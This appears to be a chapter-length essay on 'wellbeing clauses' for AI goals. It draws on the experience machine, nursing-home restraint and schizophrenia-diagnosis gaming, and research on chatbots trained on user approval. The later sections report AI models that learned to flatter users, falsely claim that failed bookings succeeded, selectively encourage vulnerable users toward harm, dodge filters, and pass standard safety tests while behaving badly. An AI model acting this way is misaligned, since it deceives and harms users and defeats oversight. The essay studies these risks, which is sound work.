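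Fred Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism allows a hedonist to accept step 4. Pleasure is still the only good, but pleasure in something true is worth more than the same pleasure in something false. A machine user's pleasure in being a famous novelist would therefore count for less than a real novelist's. A wellbeing clause based on this view would count against the machine, but the AI would have to check what people take pleasure in and whether it is true, which it couldn't learn by measuring the pleasure alone.

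### What the case can still show

Eden Lin thinks the question of what people would choose is a distraction. He instead compares two lives that are identical as experienced, one in reality and one in a machine. If the real life is better for the person, something besides experience must matter. Nobody has to leave a familiar life or predict what a machine would feel like to make this comparison. Crisp, a hedonist, uses a similar one.

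The intuition that a real life is better than one in the machine is weaker when the two lives contain identical experiences. Bramble finds it much more natural to say that two such lives are equally good than to say that someone should plug in halfway through life. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also suspect that people prefer the real life on moral grounds, because it contributes something to the world. But if the intuition is right, felt wellbeing is not all that counts, and a wellbeing clause should include something about reality.

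The comparison doesn't show how much reality is worth, and an AI that trades goods against each other would need to know. Suppose that the machine has the same survival score as the guarded cells, 99.9, and a W of 10, while the free society has 95 and 7. Let r be the value of living in reality, in points on the same scale as W. With the weight w as before, the free society wins if

95 + w(7 + r) > 99.9 + 10w,

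or

r > 3 + 4.9/w.

At a weight of 1, reality would have to be worth more than 7.9 points, which exceeds the free society's entire felt wellbeing. At a weight of 2 it would have to be worth more than 5.45, and r must exceed 3 however large the weight. Rowland's survey suggests most people put r above zero, but the answers about Boris suggest many people would give up reality for enough pleasure. A designer would not keep people out of the tanks by adding a small bonus for reality because nearly everyone prefers it when they lose no pleasure by choosing it.

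### Real goods in virtual worlds

The AI could also improve the machine until it contained some of the missing goods. The Church Life Journal's *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who notes that ordinary virtual reality is not entirely preprogrammed. People in an interactive virtual world make real choices. Chalmers holds more generally that virtual worlds can be genuine realities in which people live meaningful lives.

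This weakens some of Nozick's reasons. A user who decides to help a stranger at some apparent sacrifice has made a generous decision, so there is now a fact about what the user is like. If several people share the world, their friendships are real as well. Users could also have real achievements there, such as proving a theorem or composing a symphony. Nozick accepted that a shared machine might be less objectionable than a solitary one, but he still objected to it because people want the world they share to be actual.

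If the users also know that they are in a virtual world, little deception remains. Their life might then score quite highly under a clause that lists friendship, achievement and autonomy, and that score could be right. But their bodies are still in tanks, and the AI still controls what they perceive. They can have many real choices inside the simulation and no power over the system that runs it. A clause could detect this kind of confinement only if it covered whether people can leave and whether they can change how the AI treats them.

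### Choosing the machine and being put in it

Nozick's readers decide for themselves whether to plug in, but a guardian could put people in the machine while they slept. Bramble uses this possibility to test theories of wellbeing, and thinks that being plugged in still would not be best for the sleeper. People can object to what the guardian does without settling that question. A hedonist can consistently believe that the machine is best for everyone and that nobody may put a competent adult in it without consent, just as a doctor may not perform a beneficial operation on a patient who refuses.

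Hedonistic utilitarianism does come close to implying this, because it requires agents to produce as much happiness overall as they can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a hedonistic utilitarian would normally refuse the machine, to stay outside and persuade others to enter. An AI that maximises human happiness would always have that reason to stay outside, and it could force people to enter if persuasion failed.

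A rule requiring consent would prevent the use of force, and nobody would need to measure wellbeing to apply it. But it leaves the AI free to influence the conditions under which people decide. Almost all of De Brigard's students preferred the machine to prison, so the AI could get people to enter the machine by letting life outside deteriorate. Weijers's second survey suggests a gentler method, in which the AI first admits the people who want to go. Each departure would then give their friends and relatives less reason to stay. Everyone might consent, including people who would have refused if the others had stayed.

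Consent should also be revocable, but the machine makes this difficult because users don't know they have consented to anything. The regular breaks in Nozick's first version help. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, imagined a company that interrupts its clients' programmes every ten years to ask whether they want to continue. Clients would have to decide in an unfamiliar room, while remembering a whole life inside the machine. De Brigard's results suggest that many would go back, whatever the outside world was like.

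A survival mandate adds a difficulty that Nozick's examples don't have. It requires humanity to continue for many generations, so there would have to be children, and those born in the machine would not have chosen it. The AI could wake them as adults and offer them the outside world, but by then they would have known only the machine.

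## Nursing homes and happiness surveys

Nozick's tanks are hypothetical, but many people already live in places they can't easily leave, where staff control most of their day. American nursing homes have had a legal duty to promote their residents' wellbeing since 1990, and their record shows what can happen once officials measure how well an institution treats people. The comparison with AI is only an analogy. Unlike a single-minded optimiser, nurses and managers are short of time, worry about money and inspections, and in many cases care about the residents. A powerful AI could search for loopholes far more thoroughly than they did, or it could lack their reasons for looking.

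### Restraint in the name of safety

In the 1980s, staff in American nursing homes commonly tied residents to beds and chairs. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the homes, says in *Release of Report* (2008) that people widely accepted restraints as a way to manage residents who wandered or became agitated. Many staff and families believed that restraints prevented injuries. This was a small-scale version of the confinement loophole, in which the goal was preventing falls rather than ensuring survival.

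Congress passed the Nursing Home Reform Act in 1987, after decades of scandals about poor care. Its text, published by the Social Security Administration as *Requirements for, and Assuring Quality of Care in, Skilled Nursing Facilities*, gives homes a broad duty to help each resident attain or maintain the "highest practicable physical, mental, and psychosocial well-being". Because the duty applies to each resident, a home cannot make up for one person's misery with another's contentment. A narrower provision gives residents the right to be free from physical or chemical restraints that staff impose for discipline or convenience and that no medical symptom requires. A chemical restraint is a drug that staff use to subdue someone.

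According to CMS, 21.1% of residents were restrained daily in 1991 and still 20.1% in 1994, but the share fell to 10.0% in 2000 and 5.0% in 2007. These figures start after the rules took effect in October 1990, so they don't show the rate before then. Hawes, Mor and colleagues (1997), in *The OBRA-87 Nursing Home Regulations and Implementation of the Resident Assessment Instrument*, sent research nurses to 254 homes in ten states in 1990 and again in 1993, and found that the share of restrained residents fell from 37.4% to 28.1%. Their percentages are higher than CMS's partly because they counted any restraint in the previous week, including chairs that prevent standing. *Risk Factors for Physical Restraint Use in Nursing Homes* reports a similar decline, from 36% in 1990 to 26% in 1993 and 17% in 1996, though the last figure comes from a different survey.

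The law probably caused much of the decline, but we can't tell how much from these figures, because they include no homes outside the law for comparison. Opinion was also already turning against restraints, and CMS says the Act "crystallized a growing consensus." Publishing each home's restraint rate can explain only the end of the decline. According to CMS, it adopted the rate as one of its improved quality measures in late 2003, when the national figure had already fallen to 8.5%. Before then, inspectors had cited homes for restraining people without a clear medical reason, and staff had learned other ways to look after residents who wandered.

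Neufeld (1999), in *Restraint reduction reduces serious injuries among nursing home residents*, followed 16 homes with 2,075 beds through a two-year programme of staff training and advice. Restraint fell from 41% to 4%. Moderate and serious injuries fell from 7.5% to 4.4%, although many people had expected more injuries once the restraints came off. Falls and minor injuries became more common. A smaller study, summarised in the Center for Health Design's *Relationship between physical restraint removal and falls and injuries*, found fewer falls as well, and seven of its eight serious injuries happened to restrained residents. A Cochrane review of medical research up to August 2022 concluded that reducing restraint did not lead to more people falling.

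The nursing homes are an easier case than the guarded cells in the worked ranking, because tying residents down made them little safer, if at all. Accurate evidence about safety was therefore a reason to stop. An AI's guarded quarters might really be safer than a free society, and in that case better evidence about safety would not be a reason to let people out.

### From straps to drugs

Antipsychotic drugs, which doctors use to treat schizophrenia and similar disorders, can also sedate people. The US Food and Drug Administration has not approved them for dementia and warns that they raise the risk of death in elderly patients who have it. *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026), from the inspector general's office at the US health department (HHS OIG), describes how some homes used them anyway. One home gave an antipsychotic to a woman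 over 100 because she carried dolls and talked happily about her "babies". Another drugged a woman who became upset when staff sprayed her in the shower, although she was much calmer when they poured the water from a cup. Nurses in Louisiana gave an 88-year-old an extra dose nearly every night to "keep it smooth sailing", as one of them put it.

The drugs could make residents quiet, but the woman with the dolls had been happy before she was medicated. An AI that judged wellbeing by how rarely people shouted or resisted might give a home full of sedated residents a high score. An AI that measured how residents felt might not, since these drugs are not known to produce bliss. They are more like the fixed grin in Bostrom's example than the dopamine drip.

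The evidence mostly suggests that homes did not simply replace straps with drugs after 1987. Hawes and colleagues found no significant change in antipsychotic use between 1990 and 1993, after adjusting for changes in who lived in the homes. In a study summarised in AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, staff training and advice reduced restraint without increasing the use of psychoactive drugs. *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes Campaign* reports that antipsychotic use declined after the Act, then rose in the late 1990s and 2000s as doctors turned to newer drugs that they believed were safer. By the end of 2011, 23.9% of residents were taking antipsychotics, not counting those with any of three conditions that CMS treats as good reasons to prescribe them.

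### A diagnosis that improves the score

In 2012 CMS and its partners began a national campaign to reduce antipsychotic use and improve dementia care. That July CMS started publishing the percentage of each home's long-stay residents who received the drugs. In 2015 it added this measure to its star ratings, which families use to choose a home. The measure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome, so that homes don't lose stars for caring for people who may need the drugs. But until 2026 the homes themselves reported both the drugs and the diagnoses.

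A home with 100 residents, 20 of them on antipsychotics and none with an exempt condition, has a rate of 20%. If staff add schizophrenia to the records of 15 people who take the drugs, the calculation excludes those 15. The home then reports 5 residents out of 85, or about 6%, although all 20 still take the drugs.

The national figures improved a great deal. *Impact of national partnership to improve dementia care on antipsychotic use duration* cites CMS's own count, in which antipsychotic use fell from 23.9% in 2011 to 14.5% in 2021. Part of this fall is certainly real. HHS OIG's *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2022) used prescription claims, which false diagnoses don't affect, and still found a substantial decline among long-stay residents aged 65 and over. It also looked at other drugs that act on the mind:

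| Residents prescribed | 2011 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Antipsychotics | 31% | 22% |
| Anticonvulsants | 28% | 40% |
| Any psychotropic drug | about 80% | about 80% |

Anticonvulsants treat epilepsy and some kinds of nerve pain, but they can also affect behaviour, and CMS's measure did not count them. The table fits the pattern in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, where an AI blocked from giving one drug switches to a similar one. It doesn't prove that homes switched drugs in response to the measure, because HHS OIG did not check medical records to find out why doctors prescribed them. Short staffing may explain some of the prescribing. In 2019, 81% of residents in homes with the fewest registered nurses per resident had claims for psychotropic drugs, compared with 75% in homes with the most.

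The evidence of false diagnoses is stronger. HHS OIG found that homes reported 35% more residents with schizophrenia in 2019 than in 2015. The number of these residents with no matching diagnosis in two years of Medicare claims nearly tripled, from 6,465 to 19,009. In 2019, more than three quarters of this group had been prescribed an antipsychotic. One five-star home reported 36 residents with schizophrenia, but only three had a claim to support it. *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use* (Chen and Grabowski, 2023) found matching claims for just 54.8% of the schizophrenia diagnoses that homes reported in 2018 and 2019. Homes also left out about 12% of the antipsychotic use that appeared in prescription claims, which improved their scores too.

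A missing claim doesn't prove that a diagnosis is false, since claims data can be incomplete. The timing is not entirely clear either. Lucas, Bowblis and colleagues (2019), in *Public Reporting of NH Antipsychotic Use*, compared homes that had to report the measure with homes that didn't. In the homes that had to report, exempting diagnoses rose only from 2014, although publication had begun in 2012. The rise was especially marked among residents aged 65 and over. Schizophrenia usually appears in the teens or early adulthood, so a rise in new cases among elderly people is hard to explain medically. Lucas and colleagues concluded that antipsychotic use had fallen, but perhaps by less than people expected.

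### What staff told the inspectors

Some staff told federal inspectors why nurses added diagnoses, which statistics can't show. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) draws on reports of 40 inspections between 2018 and 2021. In one report, a director of nursing said that "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures". At one home, the reported share of residents who counted towards the measure fell from more than 80% to 5% within a few years as staff systematically added the diagnosis. If drug use had not changed, staff would have had to add the diagnosis for about 79 of every 80 residents on the drugs to get that result.

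Some homes' electronic records alerted nurses to anyone who was taking an antipsychotic without a schizophrenia diagnosis. Company officials told two homes to diagnose schizophrenia in residents on antipsychotics who had any of more than 200 conditions, including epilepsy, anxiety and coma. Other staff sent CMS "corrections" that falsified accurate assessments they had already submitted. A medical director diagnosed a 77-year-old with schizophrenia without seeing or evaluating the patient, and said he did so because he had prescribed antipsychotics.

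HHS OIG selected the 40 inspections partly because they had found misuse of these drugs, so they don't show how common the practice is. They do show that some homes deliberately added diagnoses to raise their ratings. Unlike a single optimiser, these institutions had several employees who thought the practice was wrong and objected, and in one home the director of nursing refused to sign assessments until they gave in.

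The false records harmed residents as well as distorting the statistics. Staff treated some people with dementia as if they had schizophrenia, so those residents did not get suitable care, and sometimes attributed the symptoms of an infection to the disorder. Williamson's humanoids similarly attribute Sledge's dissent to a tumour. In both cases, whoever controls the diagnosis can decide whether the protective rule applies.

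### Changes to the measure up to 2026

CMS began routine audits of schizophrenia reporting in early 2023 and has lowered the ratings of homes whose records don't support the diagnoses. Fortune (2023) reported that the agency had no plans to notify the relatives of residents with false diagnoses. Shekinah Fashaw-Walters, a researcher quoted in the article, had found that schizophrenia diagnoses were rising among Black residents compared with white ones, and she hoped the audits would narrow the gap.

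A larger change took effect on 28 January 2026, when CMS began adding insurance claims to the homes' own reports of drug use and using claims to check the diagnoses that exempt a resident. In *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025), CMS estimated that this would raise the national rate from 14.64% to 16.98%. The increase comes from counting existing prescriptions more completely.

The new data also caused errors. WHCA, a nursing-home trade group, reported in *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation* that CMS had wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia and planned a correction for April. AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure* describes a second correction, scheduled for October, for hospice patients, who made up about 2% of the residents in the measure. Both problems are minor compared with systematic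 false diagnosis. A more serious limitation is that the measure still covers only antipsychotics, so a home could improve its score by switching residents to another sedating drug.

CMS told the HHS inspector general that it had found the cases in the report through its own inspections and had already dealt with them, which is a fair point in favour of inspection. The inspector general still lists all three of the report's recommendations as unimplemented, including making more use of data to find suspicious homes and giving families better information.

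### Happiness as a government target

Nursing homes manipulated a measure of drug use, which is only indirectly related to how residents feel. A government could instead ask people how happy they are and try to raise the average. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer are enthusiastic about happiness research but have argued against this use of it for years. In *Happiness and public choice* (2010), they objected that maximising a nation's total happiness ignores political incentives and reduces citizens to "metric stations" that only supply readings.

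Frey and Stutzer (2011), in *The use of happiness research for public policy*, criticised the assumption that a benevolent dictator will apply the results. Politicians want to stay in office, so if voters judge them by a happiness index, they have an incentive to manipulate it. A government therefore can't find the best policy simply by maximising the index. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Political economy of happiness*, added that governments have many ways to manipulate it. A government could, for example, change the wording of a question, run the survey during a holiday season or leave prisoners out of the sample. Leaving out prisoners would work much like the schizophrenia exemption, because the unhappiest people would no longer count.

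The argument holds even if happiness surveys are accurate, because Goodhart's law applies once jobs and budgets depend on the answers. Evidence from ordinary research is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because researchers usually test questionnaires on people with no reason to distort their answers.

Respondents may also have a reason to inflate their ratings. In Britain, final-year students rate their courses in the National Student Survey, and the results feed into university league tables. In a recording made public in 2008, psychology staff at Kingston University, in London, urged students to rate the department favourably. They argued that a poor result would make employers think less of the students' degrees. The body that funded English universities then excluded the department from that year's results.

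The Kingston staff didn't have to improve the course or alter any data. The students would have filled in the forms themselves, and they could benefit from a false answer just as their lecturers could. If a government sent extra money to unhappy regions, citizens would likewise gain by exaggerating their misery. An AI with a clause about reported wellbeing could give people similar reasons to answer in its favor, and developers who train chatbots on users' approval have to consider the same risk.

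One university department is too small a sample to show how often coaching happens. Frey and Stutzer's case is also limited, because they argue from incentives and do not document a government that manipulated a national happiness index. The nursing homes make their argument more credible, since some homes falsified medical records to improve their star ratings, and a star rating is probably worth less to a manager than an election is to a politician.

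### What protected residents

The Act's prohibition on physical restraint was much easier to enforce than its general duty, because inspectors can see a strap but have no instrument that shows whether a person with dementia has reached the highest practicable wellbeing. Chemical restraint falls between the two in difficulty. The same pill may be treatment or restraint depending on why staff give it, so inspectors have to rely on the recorded reason, which some homes falsified.

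The most useful records were ones that the homes did not write. Prescription claims showed drugs that the homes had left out of their reports, and diagnoses from hospitals and outside doctors showed how many of the homes' schizophrenia diagnoses had no support elsewhere. These sources aren't perfectly independent, since a doctor who works with a home can also submit a false claim, but a home would have to corrupt several sets of records instead of one.

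Inspectors gathered information that no database contains by watching residents and talking to staff and families. Much of the evidence of deliberate falsification came from employees who answered inspectors' questions. But inspections cost money. CMS says its inspection budget has not grown since 2015, while complaint investigations have increased by more than 20%, and routine inspections stopped for more than a year during the COVID-19 pandemic.

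Cochrane's *Interventions for preventing and reducing the use of physical restraints* found that nursing homes can use less restraint without more falls when supportive managers let frontline staff change how they work. Outside enforcement may have worked partly by strengthening people inside the homes who already wanted to untie residents.

The law also gives residents the right to complain about their care without reprisal. They or their families can use it only if they know what staff are doing, and several families learned of a schizophrenia diagnosis only when an inspector asked about it. Complaining can also be dangerous if the institution interprets the complaint. A woman with dementia in a Virginia home became upset and made noise at night when staff took a long time to answer her call light. The home gave her an antipsychotic and recorded night-time yelling as the reason. An outside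 inspector later cited the home for using a chemical restraint.

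## Chatbots trained on user approval

The Kingston lecturers had to ask their students for good ratings, but a company can train its chatbot to earn them, because users already press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath its answers. Training a chatbot to collect thumbs-ups gives it a goal close to the one that a clause about reported wellbeing would set. One common result is sycophancy, in which the chatbot excessively agrees with, flatters or validates its users.

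Chatbots are a limited test of such a clause. They influence people through conversation and don't control anyone's brain or living conditions, and none of the systems described here has a survival mandate. Their behaviour can show how rewarding approval affects a chatbot's honesty and the quality of its advice, and whether people who approve of an AI are better off, but it can't show that a powerful AI would confine or drug people.

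### How a rating becomes a training signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps in training a chatbot. Engineers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of ideal answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals rate the answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

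People can't rate every answer a model writes during training. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how developers commonly solve this. They collect human ratings, train a second model to predict them, and use the predictions of this "preference model" as a reward. The chatbot then learns from predicted ratings, and the ratings are quick reactions to answers whose consequences the user may not yet know. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) adds that the preferences such methods learn do not necessarily match broader ideas of flourishing.

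An example with invented numbers shows why the balance between signals matters. A user describes a quarrel with a sister and asks who was right. A frank answer that points out the user's share of the blame scores 8 on accuracy and helpfulness and 6 on predicted approval. A flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If approval has weight u, the totals are 8 + 6u and 5 + 9u, so the flattering answer scores higher once u exceeds 1. Developers can therefore produce flattery without asking for it, either by raising the weight on approval or by weakening the signals that counteract it.

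### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI believes that something like this happened in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

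OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days. It said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on 2 May, it said that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

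OpenAI called this an early assessment. The company made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data. OpenAI still considered that data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the model on sets of prepared questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and their ratings, preferences and usage are compared with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable numbers and released the update.

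The A/B tests were not an independent check, because they relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had helped to train the model, and a model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a measure. The closest thing OpenAI had to an independent check, like the insurance claims that exposed false diagnoses in nursing homes, was the expert testers' unease. The company later admitted that it should have paid closer attention to their concerns.

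OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That should help, because flattery that pleases someone today may disappoint them in a month. But long-term satisfaction still depends on what users report and, as Hibbard conceded, an AI could raise it by changing people.

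The episode is also evidence that correction can work. Users complained, OpenAI had an older version to go back to, and the model could not resist being replaced. Goertzel's critic worried about a guardian that would have none of these safeguards.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied approval as a reward more directly. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose developers had already trained it to behave safely, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations they trained the model towards the answers with good ratings and away from those with bad ones, then repeated the process. They used four settings:

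- In conversations resembling therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or turn violent, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed and users could not see the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.
- Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
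- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had shown almost none in most of the settings. Larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same way.

In these experiments, bad behaviour could win any user's approval. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hearing a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which as few as 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background details in the conversation, and it gave harmful encouragement only to them and appropriate advice to everyone else. The details often implied that the person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot,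 but the result also held when they didn't.

Training for approval favours a model that gives harmful encouragement only to the users who reward it, as long as there is some sign of who they are. Suppose that 2 users in 100 give a thumbs-up only to harmful encouragement and the other 98 only to sound advice. A model that always gives sound advice gets 98 thumbs-ups, and one that always gives harmful encouragement gets 2. A model that can tell the users apart and responds accordingly gets all 100.

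This kind of harm is easy to miss. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Under a clause about average satisfaction, the change would count as an improvement, from 98 to 100.

#### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, the model's harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. But the extra examples improved its scores on standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.

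They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking service, filtering led the model to stop claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes this pattern in a thought experiment, and here it appeared in a trained model. The new behaviour was harder for a filter to catch because a question about the weather can be innocent.

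Published tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores were no different from those of the original model. A general test is unlikely to include the specific cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

When asked to reason in writing before replying, the model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and its reasoning often showed a willingness to deceive people for their own supposed good. In METR's tests, o3 could at least identify its cheating as unwanted, whereas here training had distorted the explanation as well as the behaviour. This suggests that a developer could not confirm that an AI was following a wellbeing clause by checking whether it kept mentioning wellbeing. It doesn't prove that the model intended to manipulate users, because written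 reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches an answer.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward harm, and described the setting about trying something harmful as unrealistic. The results show what training can produce if some users respond this way, but not how many people do. However, Williams and colleagues cite evidence involving real evaluators: Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who judge their factual and coding answers.

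### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments have measured how a chatbot's agreement affects people's judgement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

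Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic AI, which endorsed what they had done about as readily as commercial chatbots do, and the rest talked to one that disapproved. People who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, a difference of about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or take other steps to repair the relationship.

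Participants still preferred the sycophantic AI. Across the experiments, they rated its answers between 9% and 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A person who felt this way would answer a satisfaction survey sincerely, so a check for lying would find nothing wrong.

Two obvious remedies did not reduce the advice's influence on participants' judgements. Advice in a neutral, machine-like tone influenced them as much as advice in a warm tone. Telling them that the advice came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

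The size of the effect is harder to interpret than its direction. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that approved with one that disapproved and had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may exist because criticism made people more apologetic. Some participants may also have been right in their real conflicts, in which case the AI gave good advice by agreeing with them. All participants were English speakers in the United States, and the experiments measured what they intended to do, not whether they later reconciled with anyone.

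### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

A single conversation may matter little if friends and relatives correct its effects, so *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated conversations in a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Participants were randomly assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to a control group with no AI. Cheng's experiments had lacked a neutral comparison. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits. All three versions of the AI used the same release of GPT-4o with different instructions.

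Participants felt better after conversations with the sycophantic AI and found them more helpful. The wider results were less favourable:

| Measure | Sycophantic AI | Neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact, out of 7 | 5.51 | 5.70 |
| How much more understood people felt by other people than by the AI, in points | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Time spent with others | no significant difference | |
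| Emotional wellbeing over the trial | no significant difference | |

Which chatbot ranks higher depends on what a clause measures. The sycophantic AI ranks higher on how people feel straight after a conversation, the two are about equal on emotional wellbeing over the three weeks, and the neutral AI ranks higher on satisfaction with social life. A record of how people spent their time would not have shown the decline in satisfaction, because they saw friends and family about as much as before.

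Social satisfaction probably fell because people's expectations changed. They felt almost as well understood by the sycophantic AI as by the people in their lives, with much less effort. A statistical analysis linked the fall to the narrowing gap between how well understood they felt by the AI and by other people, and not to feeling understood by the AI alone. In a separate experiment with 592 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI led participants to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. If an AI can shift what people expect from one another, their later preferences are a less reliable guide to whether it has helped them.

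The decline of 0.19 points is small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, where uncritical support was most likely to do harm. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, point out that the trial mainly reports comparisons between the sycophantic and neutral versions, although it had a group without AI. The trial is therefore better evidence about sycophancy than about whether using a chatbot is good for people.

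Giving users a choice doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to let users choose between several default personalities, which respects their wishes but may give many of them the flattery the company was trying to remove.

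### What users approve of in real conversations

The experiments do not show how often harmful conversations happen in ordinary use, or how users rate them. Sharma and colleagues had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that the AI would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements, or take over decisions that ought to express the user's values. In some severe cases, the AI confirmed a user's belief that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote all of a user's romantic messages and told them how many hours to wait before sending the next one.

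Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, but that would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those on software.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. When the transcript contained signs that harm had already occurred, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who had sent an AI-written message and found that it didn't express what they felt gave lower ratings than average, but users who had adopted a false belief with the AI's help still gave higher ones.

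The method explains part of that contrast, because researchers identified the regretted messages largely by looking for expressions of regret. The result for false beliefs is more troubling, because a person who thinks a chatbot has uncovered a conspiracy has reason to be grateful to it and will keep approving of its responses until they stop believing it. Developers can use ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but here users gave favourable ratings to harmful responses without recognising the harm.

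These data can't establish that users preferred the risky answers themselves. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The share of rated conversations that were risky rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models, the users or the users' habits had changed.

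### Evidence that training can reduce sycophancy

Developers don't have to use raw approval as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answer from larger and larger samples. Picking from larger samples did not change the share of disempowering answers much. This is better than the thumbs data suggest, but a preference model that doesn't penalise disempowering answers won't reduce them either.

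More deliberate training has had a larger effect. In 2026 Anthropic trained its models Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on new data about personal guidance. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, when giving relationship guidance, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects. This is strong evidence that language models don't have to be sycophantic.

Sycophancy was also less common in Anthropic's data than one might expect from the experiments. Willison (2026) quotes the company's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Halving a 25% rate would still leave one in eight relationship conversations sycophantic.

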